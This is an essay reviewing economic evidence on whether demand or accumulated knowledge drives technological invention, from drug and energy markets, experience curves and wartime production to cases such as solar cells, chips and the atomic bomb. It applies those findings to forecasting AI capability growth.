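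The findings on early research are less certain than the contrast suggests. By the usual statistical standard, her estimate for animal tests allows for an increase of up to about 0.45 a year, close to the average number in her sample. So the effect on early research was smaller than on trials, but it may not have been zero. Her data on animal tests were also poorer, and vaccine researchers patent relatively few of their basic findings. Early research may have responded weakly because companies doubted that the policies would last long enough for it to pay.

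Late-stage work can still produce something new. In 2003, ten years after the Medicare decision, regulators approved the first new flu vaccine since 1978. It was a nasal spray that protected 85 percent of healthy adults, while the best vaccine available in 1993 was about 58 percent effective. Finkelstein's estimates imply that the Medicare policy led to this approval, but only if they hold beyond the years she studied.

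A later expansion of Medicare, Part D, gives a similar contrast. It began in 2006 and subsidised prescription drugs for older Americans. Blume-Kohout and Sood found that companies started many more clinical trials of the kinds of drug these patients used, which is the source of the 2.8 percent in the earlier table. But even an early-stage trial tests a compound that already exists. In *Market Size and Research*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021) studied the earlier stage of biomedical research and found that the larger market had no causal effect on it over the following decade.

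Acemoglu and Linn found no significant relation between drug patents and the size of the US market. But when they used the combined population of the United States, Western Europe and Japan, patents rose five to ten years before the market grew. Early research may respond to global demand, which a study of one country's policy would miss.

### Energy prices and wind power

Energy research shows that patenting can respond quickly to demand when inventors have existing knowledge to build on. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) studied US patents from 1970 to 1994 in 22 fields, including solar power and the reuse of industrial waste heat. Inventions in these fields are more valuable when energy prices are high, and the energy crises of the 1970s raised prices for reasons unrelated to inventors' capabilities. Patent applications jumped in most of the fields and were most closely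 related to energy prices in the same year.

Patenting in most of these fields nevertheless peaked in the late 1970s, while energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributed the decline to diminishing returns, meaning that inventors had used up the better opportunities. He doubted that weaker political support was the cause, because the decline began under President Carter, when support for energy research was at its highest. To test for diminishing returns, he used patent citations to measure how useful existing knowledge was to new inventors in each field and year. Both energy prices and the quality of existing knowledge had strong positive effects on patenting. Leaving out the quality of knowledge made the effect of prices look smaller than it was, because high prices had partly offset the decline in opportunities.

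Innovation can respond strongly to energy prices. ITIF's *What do we know about environmental innovation* (2019), a review from a Washington think tank, cites a study in which a 10 percent rise in fuel prices increased clean innovation by 10 percent. That elasticity of one is far above the lower drug estimate.

In wind power, the most important inventions became rarer as the market grew. During the 1980s, US policy shifted from funding research towards subsidising people who installed turbines, above all in California. Nemet (2009), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change*, found that applications for highly cited patents fell steeply just as wind power became a multi-billion-dollar market. Manufacturers had quickly settled on one basic turbine design, which left little room to sell anything very different. Investors also doubted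 that the subsidies would last long enough to reward inventions that needed years of work.

In California, strong demand was not enough to produce major inventions. This doesn't prove that demand drove them out, because the government was cutting energy research budgets over the same period. *Unlocking Clean Energy*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how, more generally, mature technologies can fill a limited market created by policy before less developed ones are ready. Growing sales may still make the mature technologies cheaper as their makers gain production experience.

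### Promising to buy a vaccine

Governments and donors sometimes create demand to encourage invention. In an advance market commitment, they promise to buy a product on set terms if companies develop it. *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011) describes a pilot for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. Companies had not expected a good return in poor countries, so donors paid a premium for the first doses, and in exchange the companies agreed to keep supplying the vaccine at a lower price.

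Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) explain in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* that the promise has to come early because of what economists call a hold-up problem. Once a company has paid for its research and factory, a powerful buyer can insist on a price that covers only the cost of production. A company that expects this may never invest. A binding commitment lets the company count on a better price.

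*Advance Market Commitments* (2020) reports that donors committed $1.5 billion to the pilot and that companies developed three vaccines. More than 150 million children received them, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives. The pilot is still weak evidence that a promise to buy can speed up discovery. A pneumococcal vaccine for young children had been on sale in the United States since 2000, so companies already knew how to make one. They mainly had to cover the strains common in poor countries and build enough production capacity. There was also no comparable disease without a commitment from which to estimate how soon the vaccines would have arrived anyway.

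Kremer and colleagues found that the best design for a vaccine commitment depends strongly on how far development has progressed. If a vaccine is almost ready, donors mainly need to ensure that companies build enough capacity, but if nobody yet knows how to make it, the reward also has to justify years of research that may fail.

### Paying for the research directly

Governments can also increase the supply of knowledge without changing the market. Quirks in the grant-review rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, gave some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) used these differences to estimate how NIH funding affects patenting. An additional $10 million in funding led to a net increase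 of 2.3 private-sector patents.

Azoulay, Li and Sampat also found that basic and applied grants helped to generate patents about equally often (*NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents*, 2017). A patent is still a long way from an approved drug, but these results may help explain why early research responds weakly to larger markets. Money can increase early research and the inventions that follow from it. However, a larger drug market may not bring much money to early research, because public agencies fund much of it and don't set their budgets according to drug sales.

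### Which findings carry over to AI

Like drug companies, AI companies choose research projects partly for profit, and their investors fund them now because they expect demand later. They may also have their own backlog of methods that worked in small experiments but that nobody has had enough compute to try at full scale. A surge of money could produce quick gains from these methods, then slower progress once developers had tried the best of them. As with drugs and energy, each further gain might also cost more than the last.

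For AI, late-stage development might mean training a larger model with a known method, and early research might mean finding a new way for models to learn. The late stage probably matters more for when capabilities arrive than the vaccine comparison suggests. A clinical trial tests a vaccine that already exists, but an AI system often gains a capability during a large training run, so paying for the run can create the capability. If the known method is inadequate, a larger run won't be enough, just as a large market did not produce radically different wind turbines.

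Sales and early research are likely to be less separate in AI. Leading AI developers do much of their own early research, using the same kind of chips as their products. Higher revenue can therefore pay for early research directly, although competition for customers may draw researchers towards quick improvements.

Revenue probably matters more as a source of funds in AI than it did in Finkelstein's study. She thought drug companies could easily raise money for promising trials, so the policies mattered mainly because they made success more profitable. An AI developer may want to train a larger model but be unable to afford the chips. More revenue would then help it pay for them, as well as strengthen its incentive to train the model. Blume-Kohout and Sood thought that both effects probably contributed to the extra drug trials after the Medicare expansion, but their estimate doesn't separate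 them.

The delays in the vaccine studies do not apply to AI. A new vaccine typically takes seven or eight years to get from the start of clinical trials to approval, whereas an AI capability can arrive without a regulator's permission. AI developers face other delays, such as building data centres.

The drug elasticities are a poor guide to the size of the effect in AI. They mostly measure how companies divide research between diseases, which is more relevant to which AI capabilities come first than to how fast AI improves overall. They also come from fairly gradual changes in markets, while AI revenue can multiply within a few years. If a market grew tenfold, an elasticity of 0.23 would imply a rate of invention about 70 percent higher, and an elasticity of one would imply a rate ten times higher. Even if one of those figures applied to AI, it would measure the effect on the number of new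 products, while the threshold model depends on the effect of additional money on the growth of effective compute.

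## Do technologies improve with time or with production?

Even a forecaster who only extends a past trend makes an assumption about what causes invention, because they must choose what to plot progress against. Plotting it against the calendar assumes that progress will continue at its usual pace whatever buyers do, while plotting it against cumulative production, meaning all the units made so far, assumes that higher demand will speed it up. The best-known rules of each kind are Moore's law and Wright's law, which roughly correspond to supply-push and demand-pull respectively.

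The two rules have forecast costs about equally well because production usually grows steadily over time. Their forecasts differ only when production departs from its trend, as American arms production did in the Second World War. Time and production each accounted for roughly half of the fall in arms costs during the war.

### Two rules for falling costs

Moore's law takes its name from Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, who observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was growing exponentially. In the general form that forecasters apply to other technologies, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year:

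cost = B · e^(−mt)

Here t is the time in years, B is the cost at the start and m is the rate of decline.

Wright's law, also called the experience curve, comes from a 1936 study of aircraft by the engineer Theodore Wright. Cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

cost = a · x^(−b)

Here x is cumulative production, a is the cost of the first unit and b determines how quickly cost falls as production grows. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles, and it equals 1 − 2^(−b). At a learning rate of 20 percent, b is about 0.32. At that rate, if the 1,000th unit costs $100, the 2,000th costs $80 and the 4,000th costs $64.

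To get dates from Wright's law, a forecaster must assume how fast production grows. If cumulative production grows by 50 percent a year and the law's exponent is −0.32, cost falls about 12 percent a year, because 1.5^(−0.32) is about 0.88.

Someone who knew only the dates and costs of this technology would see a steady 12 percent decline and might attribute it to time. The political scientist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two rules are equivalent whenever production grows exponentially, according to Scientific American's *Moore's law found to apply beyond transistors*. If cumulative production grows in proportion to e^(gt), both rules give the same costs, with b = m/g. In the example, m is 0.13 and g is 0.41, so b is again 0.32.

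The equivalence no longer holds when demand changes. The table extends the example by ten years under four assumptions about production and shows the final cost as a percentage of today's cost.

| Production over the next ten years | Cost under Moore's law | Cost under Wright's law |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative production keeps growing 50% a year | 27% | 27% |
| Cumulative production doubles every year | 27% | 11% |
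| Annual output stays at its present level | 27% | 62% |
| Production stops | 27% | 100% |

Data from the years of steady growth would fit both columns no matter how much of it there was, so a forecaster can't use past accuracy to choose between them in a boom or a slump.

### Testing the rules on past data

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared the rules using 62 technologies, among them computer memory, aluminium and beer. For each one they had 10 to 39 years of data on production and inflation-adjusted unit cost. They tested the rules by hindcasting, which meant picking a past year, fitting each rule to the data from before it, and comparing the rule's forecasts for later years with the actual costs. They repeated this for every possible pair of years.

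They tested six rules. The first three were Moore's law, Wright's law, and Wright's law with a one-year delay. The fourth, Goddard's rule, uses annual instead of cumulative production and so represents economies of scale. The fifth combines annual and cumulative production, and the sixth, from the economist William Nordhaus, combines cumulative production with time.

Wright's law produced the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's rule did worse over short periods, while Moore's law and the rule that uses both kinds of production did somewhat worse over long ones. Nordhaus's rule fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the ranking. They took its failure as a sign that learning is hard to separate from progress that comes with time. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. Under their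 error model, a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and 3 after twenty.

Sahal's argument would predict this near tie. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the b that Nagy and colleagues measured for each technology was close to m/g. Their database had too few technologies with irregular production to show which rule would hold after a change in demand.

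Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, explain that such cases are rare because cumulative production is a running total, so a good or bad year barely changes its path. For 51 products and technologies, they again found that the two rules performed similarly, even though they gave Wright's law the true production figures for the forecast years, which a real forecaster would have to predict. They concluded that Moore's law is more convenient for forecasting a future in which nothing unusual happens. Wright's law is more useful for estimating the effect of a policy, but only if production causes costs to fall.

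Some evidence suggests that improvement often doesn't depend on production. Lafond and colleagues cite Funk and Magee, who found that technologies can improve substantially with little production. In another study, Magee and colleagues measured experience by the number of patents a field produced each year. Costs still fell exponentially where patenting had not grown exponentially, which favours time over experience as the explanation.

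A short record makes either rule less reliable. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat Moore's law as a random walk with drift, in which cost follows an average trend but chance events permanently shift its level. In the simplest version, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is proportional to τ + τ²/m, where m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend (not the m above). The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. With five yearly changes and a ten-year forecast, the terms are 10 and 20, so misjudging the trend accounts for two-thirds of the expected squared error.

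### When falling prices raise production

A strong relation between production and cost can also arise because lower prices attract buyers. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, use a model by Nordhaus to show how misleading this can be. In the model, costs fall at a rate a because of time alone, and each 1 percent of extra cumulative production lowers them by a further b percent. Each 1 percent cut in price raises sales by ε percent, and demand also grows at a rate d for unrelated reasons. An analyst who credits the whole decline to production will measure an exponent of

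(a + bd) / (aε + d)

instead of b. Suppose that production has no effect on cost at all, so b is zero. Costs fall 5 percent a year anyway, a 1 percent price cut raises sales by 1 percent, and demand grows 10 percent a year on its own. The formula gives 0.05 / 0.15, or one-third, and the analyst will report a learning rate of about 21 percent for a technology in which nobody learned anything from production. A government that subsidised purchases on that basis would get no faster progress for its money.

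When production grows steadily, time and experience rise together, so adding a time trend to the analysis gives unstable estimates of their separate effects. A better test needs a large change in production that falling costs did not cause, followed by a period in which production stops growing.

### Arms production in the Second World War

American arms production met both conditions. The US Army had about 190,000 men when war broke out in Europe in September 1939 and more than 1.4 million by the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. The military bought what it needed for the fighting and gave limited weight to price. A review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory." In 1940, price was one of 12 criteria for placing contracts. By March 1942 only three remained, headed by speed of delivery, and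 price was not among them.

Orders also rose, levelled off and fell as the war changed, which helps distinguish the effect of experience from the effect of time. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the spring of 1944. The labour needed for each car fell throughout.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three datasets. The first contained monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series covering aircraft, ships and vehicles, including 23 from Ford's archives. The second gave an early and a late cost for each of 523 military products, mostly from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third contained contract price indices for ten branches or groupings of the War Department. Because manufacturers had made many of these goods before the war, the researchers estimated how much experience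 they already had. For instance, American factories had built about 60,000 aircraft before the war and 300,000 during it, so the researchers credited each model with prior experience equal to 20 percent of its wartime total.

They then estimated how much costs fell with experience and how much they fell each month regardless of experience. The learning rates in the table come from these estimates, which allow for time.

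| Data | Average monthly fall in cost | Learning rate | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost, 523 products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, War Department branches | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

They concluded from these results that experience and time had mattered about equally, and repeated that conclusion in the published version of 2022. Experience counts for more in the labour data, perhaps because those data come overwhelmingly from aircraft, a young industry that was improving quickly.

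The even split is only approximate. When the researchers compared levels of labour per unit instead of monthly changes, the time trend became much smaller and was not statistically significant. In the contract data, by contrast, the effect of experience disappeared when they gave each branch its own time trend. Different assumptions about pre-war experience also changed the split, but no plausible assumption raised the share due to time above about 70 percent.

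Products also varied a great deal. Prices rose in the branch that bought clothing and other common goods, but the main analysis of contract prices excluded that branch. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) also cites an example from outside the war: nuclear reactors, whose costs have sometimes risen with experience.

"Time" and "experience" also don't correspond exactly to push and pull. Time covers everything that would have made a product cheaper without more of it being produced. That includes methods borrowed from other factories, and the war may have created demand for those too. Experience covers anything that grew along with production, such as new machinery and research. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer had no monthly research data for individual products and don't try to separate these causes. Thompson had earlier studied the wartime Liberty cargo ships and found that most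 of the apparent learning came from investment in more equipment.

Demand was also less clearly outside the producers' control for individual factories than for the war effort as a whole. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, found that the military had directed aircraft orders to plants that were already becoming more productive, which accounts for part of the apparent learning. To address this, he used changes in the military's need for broad types of aircraft. If strategy called for more bombers, every bomber plant tended to get more orders, however efficient it was. He measured that need for each production line by the national output of the same type from all other plants.

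On this measure, 1 percent more demand raised a plant's productivity by about a third of a percent. The effect was 60 to 100 percent larger in plants already running close to capacity. Managers there had the most to gain from better methods because they could not simply add shifts. Plants moved from near-handmade production to assembly lines, and the busiest ones subcontracted more work and did more to limit absenteeism. Ilzetzki concludes that plants learn by taking deliberate steps when demand forces them to, rather than passively by repeating a task.

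Demand therefore lowered costs, though by less than a simple experience curve would suggest. In the earlier example, suppose that half of the 12 percent yearly decline came from time and half from production. If production stopped, the cost after ten years would be 52 percent of today's, compared with 27 percent under Moore's law and 100 percent under Wright's. If cumulative production doubled every year instead, the cost would be 17 percent, compared with 27 percent under Moore's law and 11 percent under Wright's.

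All of this evidence is about making known products more cheaply. Wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, and the armed forces made many of the modifications later, in separate centres. The results can't show whether the same orders would have produced the first working jet engine sooner.

### The research effort behind Moore's law

Chips provide evidence on improvements to the product itself and are the original example of progress that seems to depend on time. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, a continuous growth rate of about 35 percent a year. A forecaster in 1975 could have predicted transistor counts well for decades by extending that trend, without knowing anything about the industry's budgets.

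But the budgets had been growing all along. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They measured research effort by dividing the combined R&D spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. The growth rate of chip density equals this number multiplied by research productivity, so if density grew at a steady rate while effort rose 18-fold, productivity must have fallen to about one-eighteenth of its earlier level, a decline of about 6.8 percent a year.

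The figure depends on which research counts. Many of these firms also worked on products unrelated to Moore's law, so Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate how much of the firms' spending was relevant. Their alternative industry-wide measures put the increase in effort between 8-fold and 26-fold. They warn that missing some early research would exaggerate the rise. They found the same pattern elsewhere, including in crop yields, where research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year.

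Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating constant exponential growth as the normal result of constant effort. Going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density is a far larger step than going from one to two, so it unsurprisingly takes more people. Bloom and colleagues partly accept this, remarking that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The objection matters to whether researchers have become less productive in any meaningful sense, but not to forecasting, because the straight line still required an enormous increase in effort.

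It is harder to work out how fast chips would have improved with a fixed research budget. At 2014's research productivity, the research effort of 1971 would have increased chip density by about 2 percent a year, doubling it every 36 years instead of every two. That probably exaggerates the slowdown. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity may have fallen so fast because the industry was using up ideas so quickly, so a smaller industry would have had more easy ideas left. Their calculation also assumes, rather than tests, that research effort produces growth. Even so, it would be hard to argue that chips would have improved as fast if firms had stopped hiring.

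### Trends against the calendar in AI

Forecasters often plot AI progress by date, for example when they chart time horizons or the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Spending and training compute have also been rising. As with chips, the line on such a chart may be straight only because these inputs grew fast enough, so a straight line does not show that spending is irrelevant.

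In an illustrative case, a measure of AI ability doubles every six months while training compute quadruples every year, so a capability that needs a 64-fold improvement is three years away. If growth in compute then slows to twofold a year, the wait is still three years if progress depends only on time, but six years if it depends only on compute, and four if each contributes half of the growth. The past data fit all three cases equally well.

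Plotting ability against spending instead of dates would not show whether spending causes progress. Better AI attracts customers and investors, so spending would rise with ability even if it did little to improve AI, just as cheaper products gain buyers in Nordhaus's model. The choice of input is also fairly arbitrary. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* found that Sahal's relation holds for patents and revenue as well as for cumulative production. Almost any input that grows exponentially will therefore seem to predict progress, and the faster it has grown, the weaker its effect will seem under Sahal's formula. A forecaster who used AI revenue could get a very different exponent from one who used training compute, even with the same history of progress.

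The wartime case is a closer analogy for the cost of running existing AI models, and the chip case is a closer analogy for the arrival of new capabilities. Units sold are a poor measure of the experience behind a capability, since it can arrive before anyone has sold it. Research spending and experimental compute are better candidates, and demand can increase both even when developers learn nothing directly from sales.

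A forecast from a calendar trend is therefore best read as conditional on inputs continuing to grow as they have. A forecaster who expects investment to slow needs to adjust the trend by an amount that depends on how much of past progress came from growth in inputs. That share is hard to estimate from years in which AI spending and capability both rise steadily. The wartime researchers could estimate it only because orders for weapons eventually fell.

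## Which technologies waited for buyers, and which for knowledge?

The table below gives the date when specialists knew a workable way to make each technology, the date when someone would pay what it cost, and which came later. If buyers came later, more money could probably have produced the technology sooner, but if knowledge came later, money could have helped only by speeding up the research.

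| Technology | Workable method known | Buyers willing to pay | Came last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn, by US region | 1918 for the general method | 1930s in the Corn Belt, 1940s in much of the South | Mostly buyers |
| Cheap solar panels | 1954 for a practical cell | 1990s and 2000s for mass markets | Buyers |
| Fusion power | Not yet | In principle, since the 1950s | Knowledge |
| A drug that stops Alzheimer's disease | Not yet | For decades | Knowledge |
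| Laser | 1958 to 1960 | 1970s for mass markets | Buyers, after it had arrived |
| Picturephone | 1960s | Never, at the price asked | Buyers never came |
| Integrated circuit | 1958 to 1959 | 1950s, for military use | Knowledge |
| Atomic bomb | About 1939 to 1942 | 1942 | Government money |
| COVID-19 mRNA vaccines | By about 2017 | 2020 | Buyers |

### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn seed, which breeders make by crossing selected strains, yields about 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary seed. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted S-shaped curves to its use across the United States. This let him separate when farmers in an area began planting it from how quickly its use spread afterwards.

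The first date is close to a capability arrival, because breeders had to develop suitable hybrids separately for each locality. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) called hybrid corn a method of inventing. He dated the arrival of good seed in an area to the year when hybrids covered 10 percent of its corn acreage. This measures adoption, but the order in which areas reached 10 percent closely matched the order in which hybrids first clearly beat ordinary corn in local yield tests (a rank correlation of 0.93).

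Seed companies first sold hybrid corn in the areas with the densest markets for seed. Parts of Iowa and Illinois reached 10 percent adoption in 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia did so only after 1948. The rank correlation between market density and date of entry was about 0.7, and about 0.9 when the Southeast is excluded. The main breakthrough came in Connecticut, but commercial development began in the Corn Belt, where the seed market was denser.

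Research also affected when hybrids arrived. Public experiment stations in Minnesota and Wisconsin began work on hybrids very early, and those states got good seed sooner than their markets alone would suggest. Most southeastern stations produced little of importance until the mid-1940s. Breeders there also faced worse insects and diseases, and private seed companies met local obstacles. Hybrids therefore reached the South late partly for lack of buyers and partly for lack of research.

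Once hybrid seed was available, farmers adopted it fastest where it was most profitable. A 20 percent improvement adds 10 bushels an acre to a 50-bushel yield but only 4 to a 20-bushel yield. Profit therefore influenced both the arrival of new hybrids, since seed companies decided where to breed them, and their diffusion, since farmers decided whether to plant them.

### Solar cells

Bell Labs built the first practical solar cell in 1954. Solar panels took another six decades to become cheap enough to compete with power stations. In *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, Nemet (2019) attributes the fall in price to successive contributions from the United States, Japan, Germany, Australia and China.

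At each stage of solar power's development, some customers would pay more than the mass market. Nemet (2012), in *Solar Photovoltaics*, found that the US space programme and Department of Defense made up more than half of the world market for solar cells in the 1960s and 1970s. In orbit, the cells could compete even when their electricity cost over $200 per kilowatt-hour, at least a thousand times the later US wholesale price. Demand for solar cells in remote telephone equipment, calculators and watches then kept the industry growing through the 1980s and 1990s, when energy prices fell and governments lost interest.

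In 1994, Japan began a larger subsidy program, which paid households to install rooftop panels and shrank the payments on a published schedule. About 200,000 households had taken part by 2005, according to PBS Wisconsin. Germany's 2000 law guaranteed a price for solar electricity and quadrupled the market, and PBS Wisconsin puts the cost of that price support at about $200 billion. Chinese companies built factories on a far larger scale during the 2000s, and from 2013 China was also the largest market.

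Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, studied how the cost of a solar module fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. They wrote an equation for the cost in terms of quantities such as efficiency, silicon use and factory size, calculated how much each had contributed to the fall, and grouped these contributions by cause. R&D accounted for 59 percent of the fall, economies of scale for 22 percent and learning from routine production for 7 percent.

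They estimated that policies to enlarge the market had contributed about 60 percent. They assumed that companies did half the research and were as productive as public laboratories, so the figure includes half the savings from R&D as well as all those from scale and learning. If company research had achieved nothing, the share would be roughly a third. Both figures include savings from scale and learning that companies would presumably have made without the policies.

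Estimates of how much larger factories reduced costs also depend on the method. For 1980 to 2001, Kavlak and colleagues attributed 8 percent of the fall in costs to larger factories, whereas an earlier study by Nemet had attributed 46 percent. Nemet assumed that all costs fall as factories grow, while Kavlak and colleagues assumed this only for costs other than materials. In their model, larger factories accounted for 36 percent of the fall between 2001 and 2012, when a typical factory's yearly output grew from about 13 to 1,000 megawatts.

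Much of the necessary knowledge about solar power was older than the mass market. Almost all of the 20 most important improvements came between the mid-1970s and mid-1980s, when the United States invested over $1 billion in solar research. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues, 2025) identified 81 innovations in complete solar systems, most of which originated outside the solar industry, pv magazine reported. For example, solar manufacturers borrowed silicon techniques from chipmakers, so demand for other products, such as chips, also made solar panels cheaper.

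More demand could also raise prices for a time. Between 2005 and 2007, subsidised buyers wanted more solar panels than manufacturers could make with the available purified silicon, and panel prices rose after decades of decline. Nemet attributes roughly half of the increase to material costs and the rest to buyers' willingness to pay more.

### Fusion power and Alzheimer's disease

Fusion reactors would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei. People released this energy in a hydrogen bomb in 1952, but engineers still can't control the reaction well enough to generate useful power. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the electricity grid. ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, was due to start in 2016,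 and its managers now plan to begin research in 2034. Its cost has grown from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion.

Fusion researchers can reply that they never got enough money. In 1976, American planners estimated that a maximum effort could produce a demonstration power plant by about 1990, and that the lowest level of funding might never produce one. Funding soon fell below that lowest level. Demand for fusion was also weaker than it seems, because utilities wanted electricity and could already get it from coal, gas and ordinary nuclear plants. But the 1976 schedule was only a forecast, and nobody knows whether more money would have solved the physics problems.

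Alzheimer's disease is a clearer case, since patients have no good substitute for a cure. Millions of people have it, and an effective drug would earn billions of dollars a year. Researchers tested 244 compounds in clinical trials between 2002 and 2012, and regulators approved one, which treats symptoms. In 2023, the United States fully approved lecanemab, which slowed patients' decline by about 27 percent over 18 months and went on sale at $26,500 a year. The drug does not stop the disease, and scientists still disagree about what causes it.

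Even here, money may affect when a treatment arrives. US government funding for Alzheimer's research rose from under $500 million in 2011 to more than $3 billion a year a decade later, which let researchers pursue more explanations of the disease. Critics argue that the field had concentrated too heavily on one explanation, the build-up of a protein called amyloid. If they are right, how funders divided the money may have mattered as much as the total.

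### The laser and the Picturephone

Some technologies arrive before anyone has much use for them. Charles Townes and Arthur Schawlow published the principles of the laser in 1958, and Theodore Maiman operated the first one at Hughes Research Laboratories in May 1960. Maiman's assistant joked that it was a solution looking for a problem. Supermarkets began using lasers to scan barcodes in 1974, and CD players, which also use lasers, came in 1982.

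The military was interested earlier, but its money did not decide who built the first laser. The Pentagon gave a rival company, TRG, about $1 million to build one, while Maiman spent about $50,000. TRG also had an unusual handicap because Gordon Gould, whose ideas the project was based on, could not get security clearance to work on it.

The Picturephone, a video telephone from the American telephone company AT&T, had a clear purpose but few customers. AT&T demonstrated it at the 1964 New York World's Fair and began regular service in Pittsburgh in 1970. A subscription cost $160 a month, including 30 minutes of calls. Customers could call only the few others who had one. AT&T had hoped for 100,000 sets by 1975, but the service attracted only a few hundred subscribers, and the company gave up after spending about $500 million.

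Video calls became popular decades later, once people could make them for almost nothing on computers and phones they already owned. Dating the capability by its popularity would put it more than 30 years too late. AT&T's hopes were mistaken, but they still count as expected demand, and they were why it paid for the development.

### Integrated circuits

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines many transistors and their connections on one piece of semiconductor. Before chips, manufacturers had to wire individual transistors together. *The Integrated Circuit*, from History of Computer Communications, describes how firms and governments around the world looked for a better method from 1952 to 1959. The US Army, Navy and Air Force each paid for a different approach, but none of these became the integrated circuit.

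Jack Kilby built an integrated circuit by hand at Texas Instruments in September 1958. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor designed a version that was easier to manufacture, and Fairchild applied for a patent in July 1959. Texas Instruments apparently had military customers in mind, so demand probably influenced what Kilby worked on. But military buyers had wanted smaller and more reliable electronics for years, which suggests that the timing depended more on progress in making silicon transistors than on demand.

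The early chips were slow and cost far more than the parts they replaced. The historian Leslie Berlin, quoted in FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018), says the Defense Department would pay almost anything for a light, reliable circuit. NASA's Apollo guidance computer and the Air Force's Minuteman II missile moved chips into large-scale production. Apollo used 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, or $4 million to $6 million in total, according to the Computer History Museum's *Aerospace systems are the first applications for ICs in computers*. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) reported that the Minuteman contractor bought $16 million worth in 1965.

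| Year | US chip shipments | Government share |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% |
| 1964 | $41 million | 85% |
| 1966 | $148 million | 53% |
| 1968 | $312 million | 37% |

By late 1964, manufacturers were quoting about $3 for a simple chip in large orders. History of Computer Communications credits the volume of government purchases with the steep fall in manufacturing costs. The first commercial computer with integrated circuits shipped that year, although IBM did not ship one until 1969. Government buyers came too late to affect the date of the first chip, but they probably made cheap chips available sooner. It is harder to say how many years sooner, since manufacturers were improving their methods at the same time.

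### The atomic bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and by 1939 some physicists were warning that Germany might build a bomb. President Roosevelt tentatively approved an American bomb in January 1942 and gave final approval that December, the month of the first controlled chain reaction. The Manhattan Project tested a bomb in July 1945.

Most of the Manhattan Project's money paid for factories. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) shows that about 80 percent of the nearly $1.9 billion spent by the end of 1945 went on producing uranium and plutonium, while 4 percent went to the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs. Wellerstein argues that German scientists were not far from understanding how to make a bomb, but that Germany never came close to an industrial programme to build one. The comparison is imperfect because the Germans also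 got some of the science wrong.

The Manhattan Project also spent money to avoid waiting for answers to technical questions. Nobody knew which method of producing bomb material would work best, so the project built plants for three ways of enriching uranium as well as reactors for making plutonium. It spent another $27 million on heavy water in case graphite proved unsuitable for the reactors, but hardly used it during the war. Trying the methods one after another could have been cheaper, but would probably have taken longer.

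A large budget does not guarantee this result. In 2008 dollars, the Manhattan Project cost about $22 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The US government spent $118 billion on energy research between 1974 and 2008, with less obvious success. The Manhattan Project had a single goal and a customer that cared little about price. Energy researchers worked on many technologies, which eventually had to be clean and cheap enough for private buyers.

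### COVID-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the United States authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine 11 months later. The fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years. In July 2020 the United States agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if its vaccine worked, and in August it agreed to pay Moderna about $1.5 billion for the same number.

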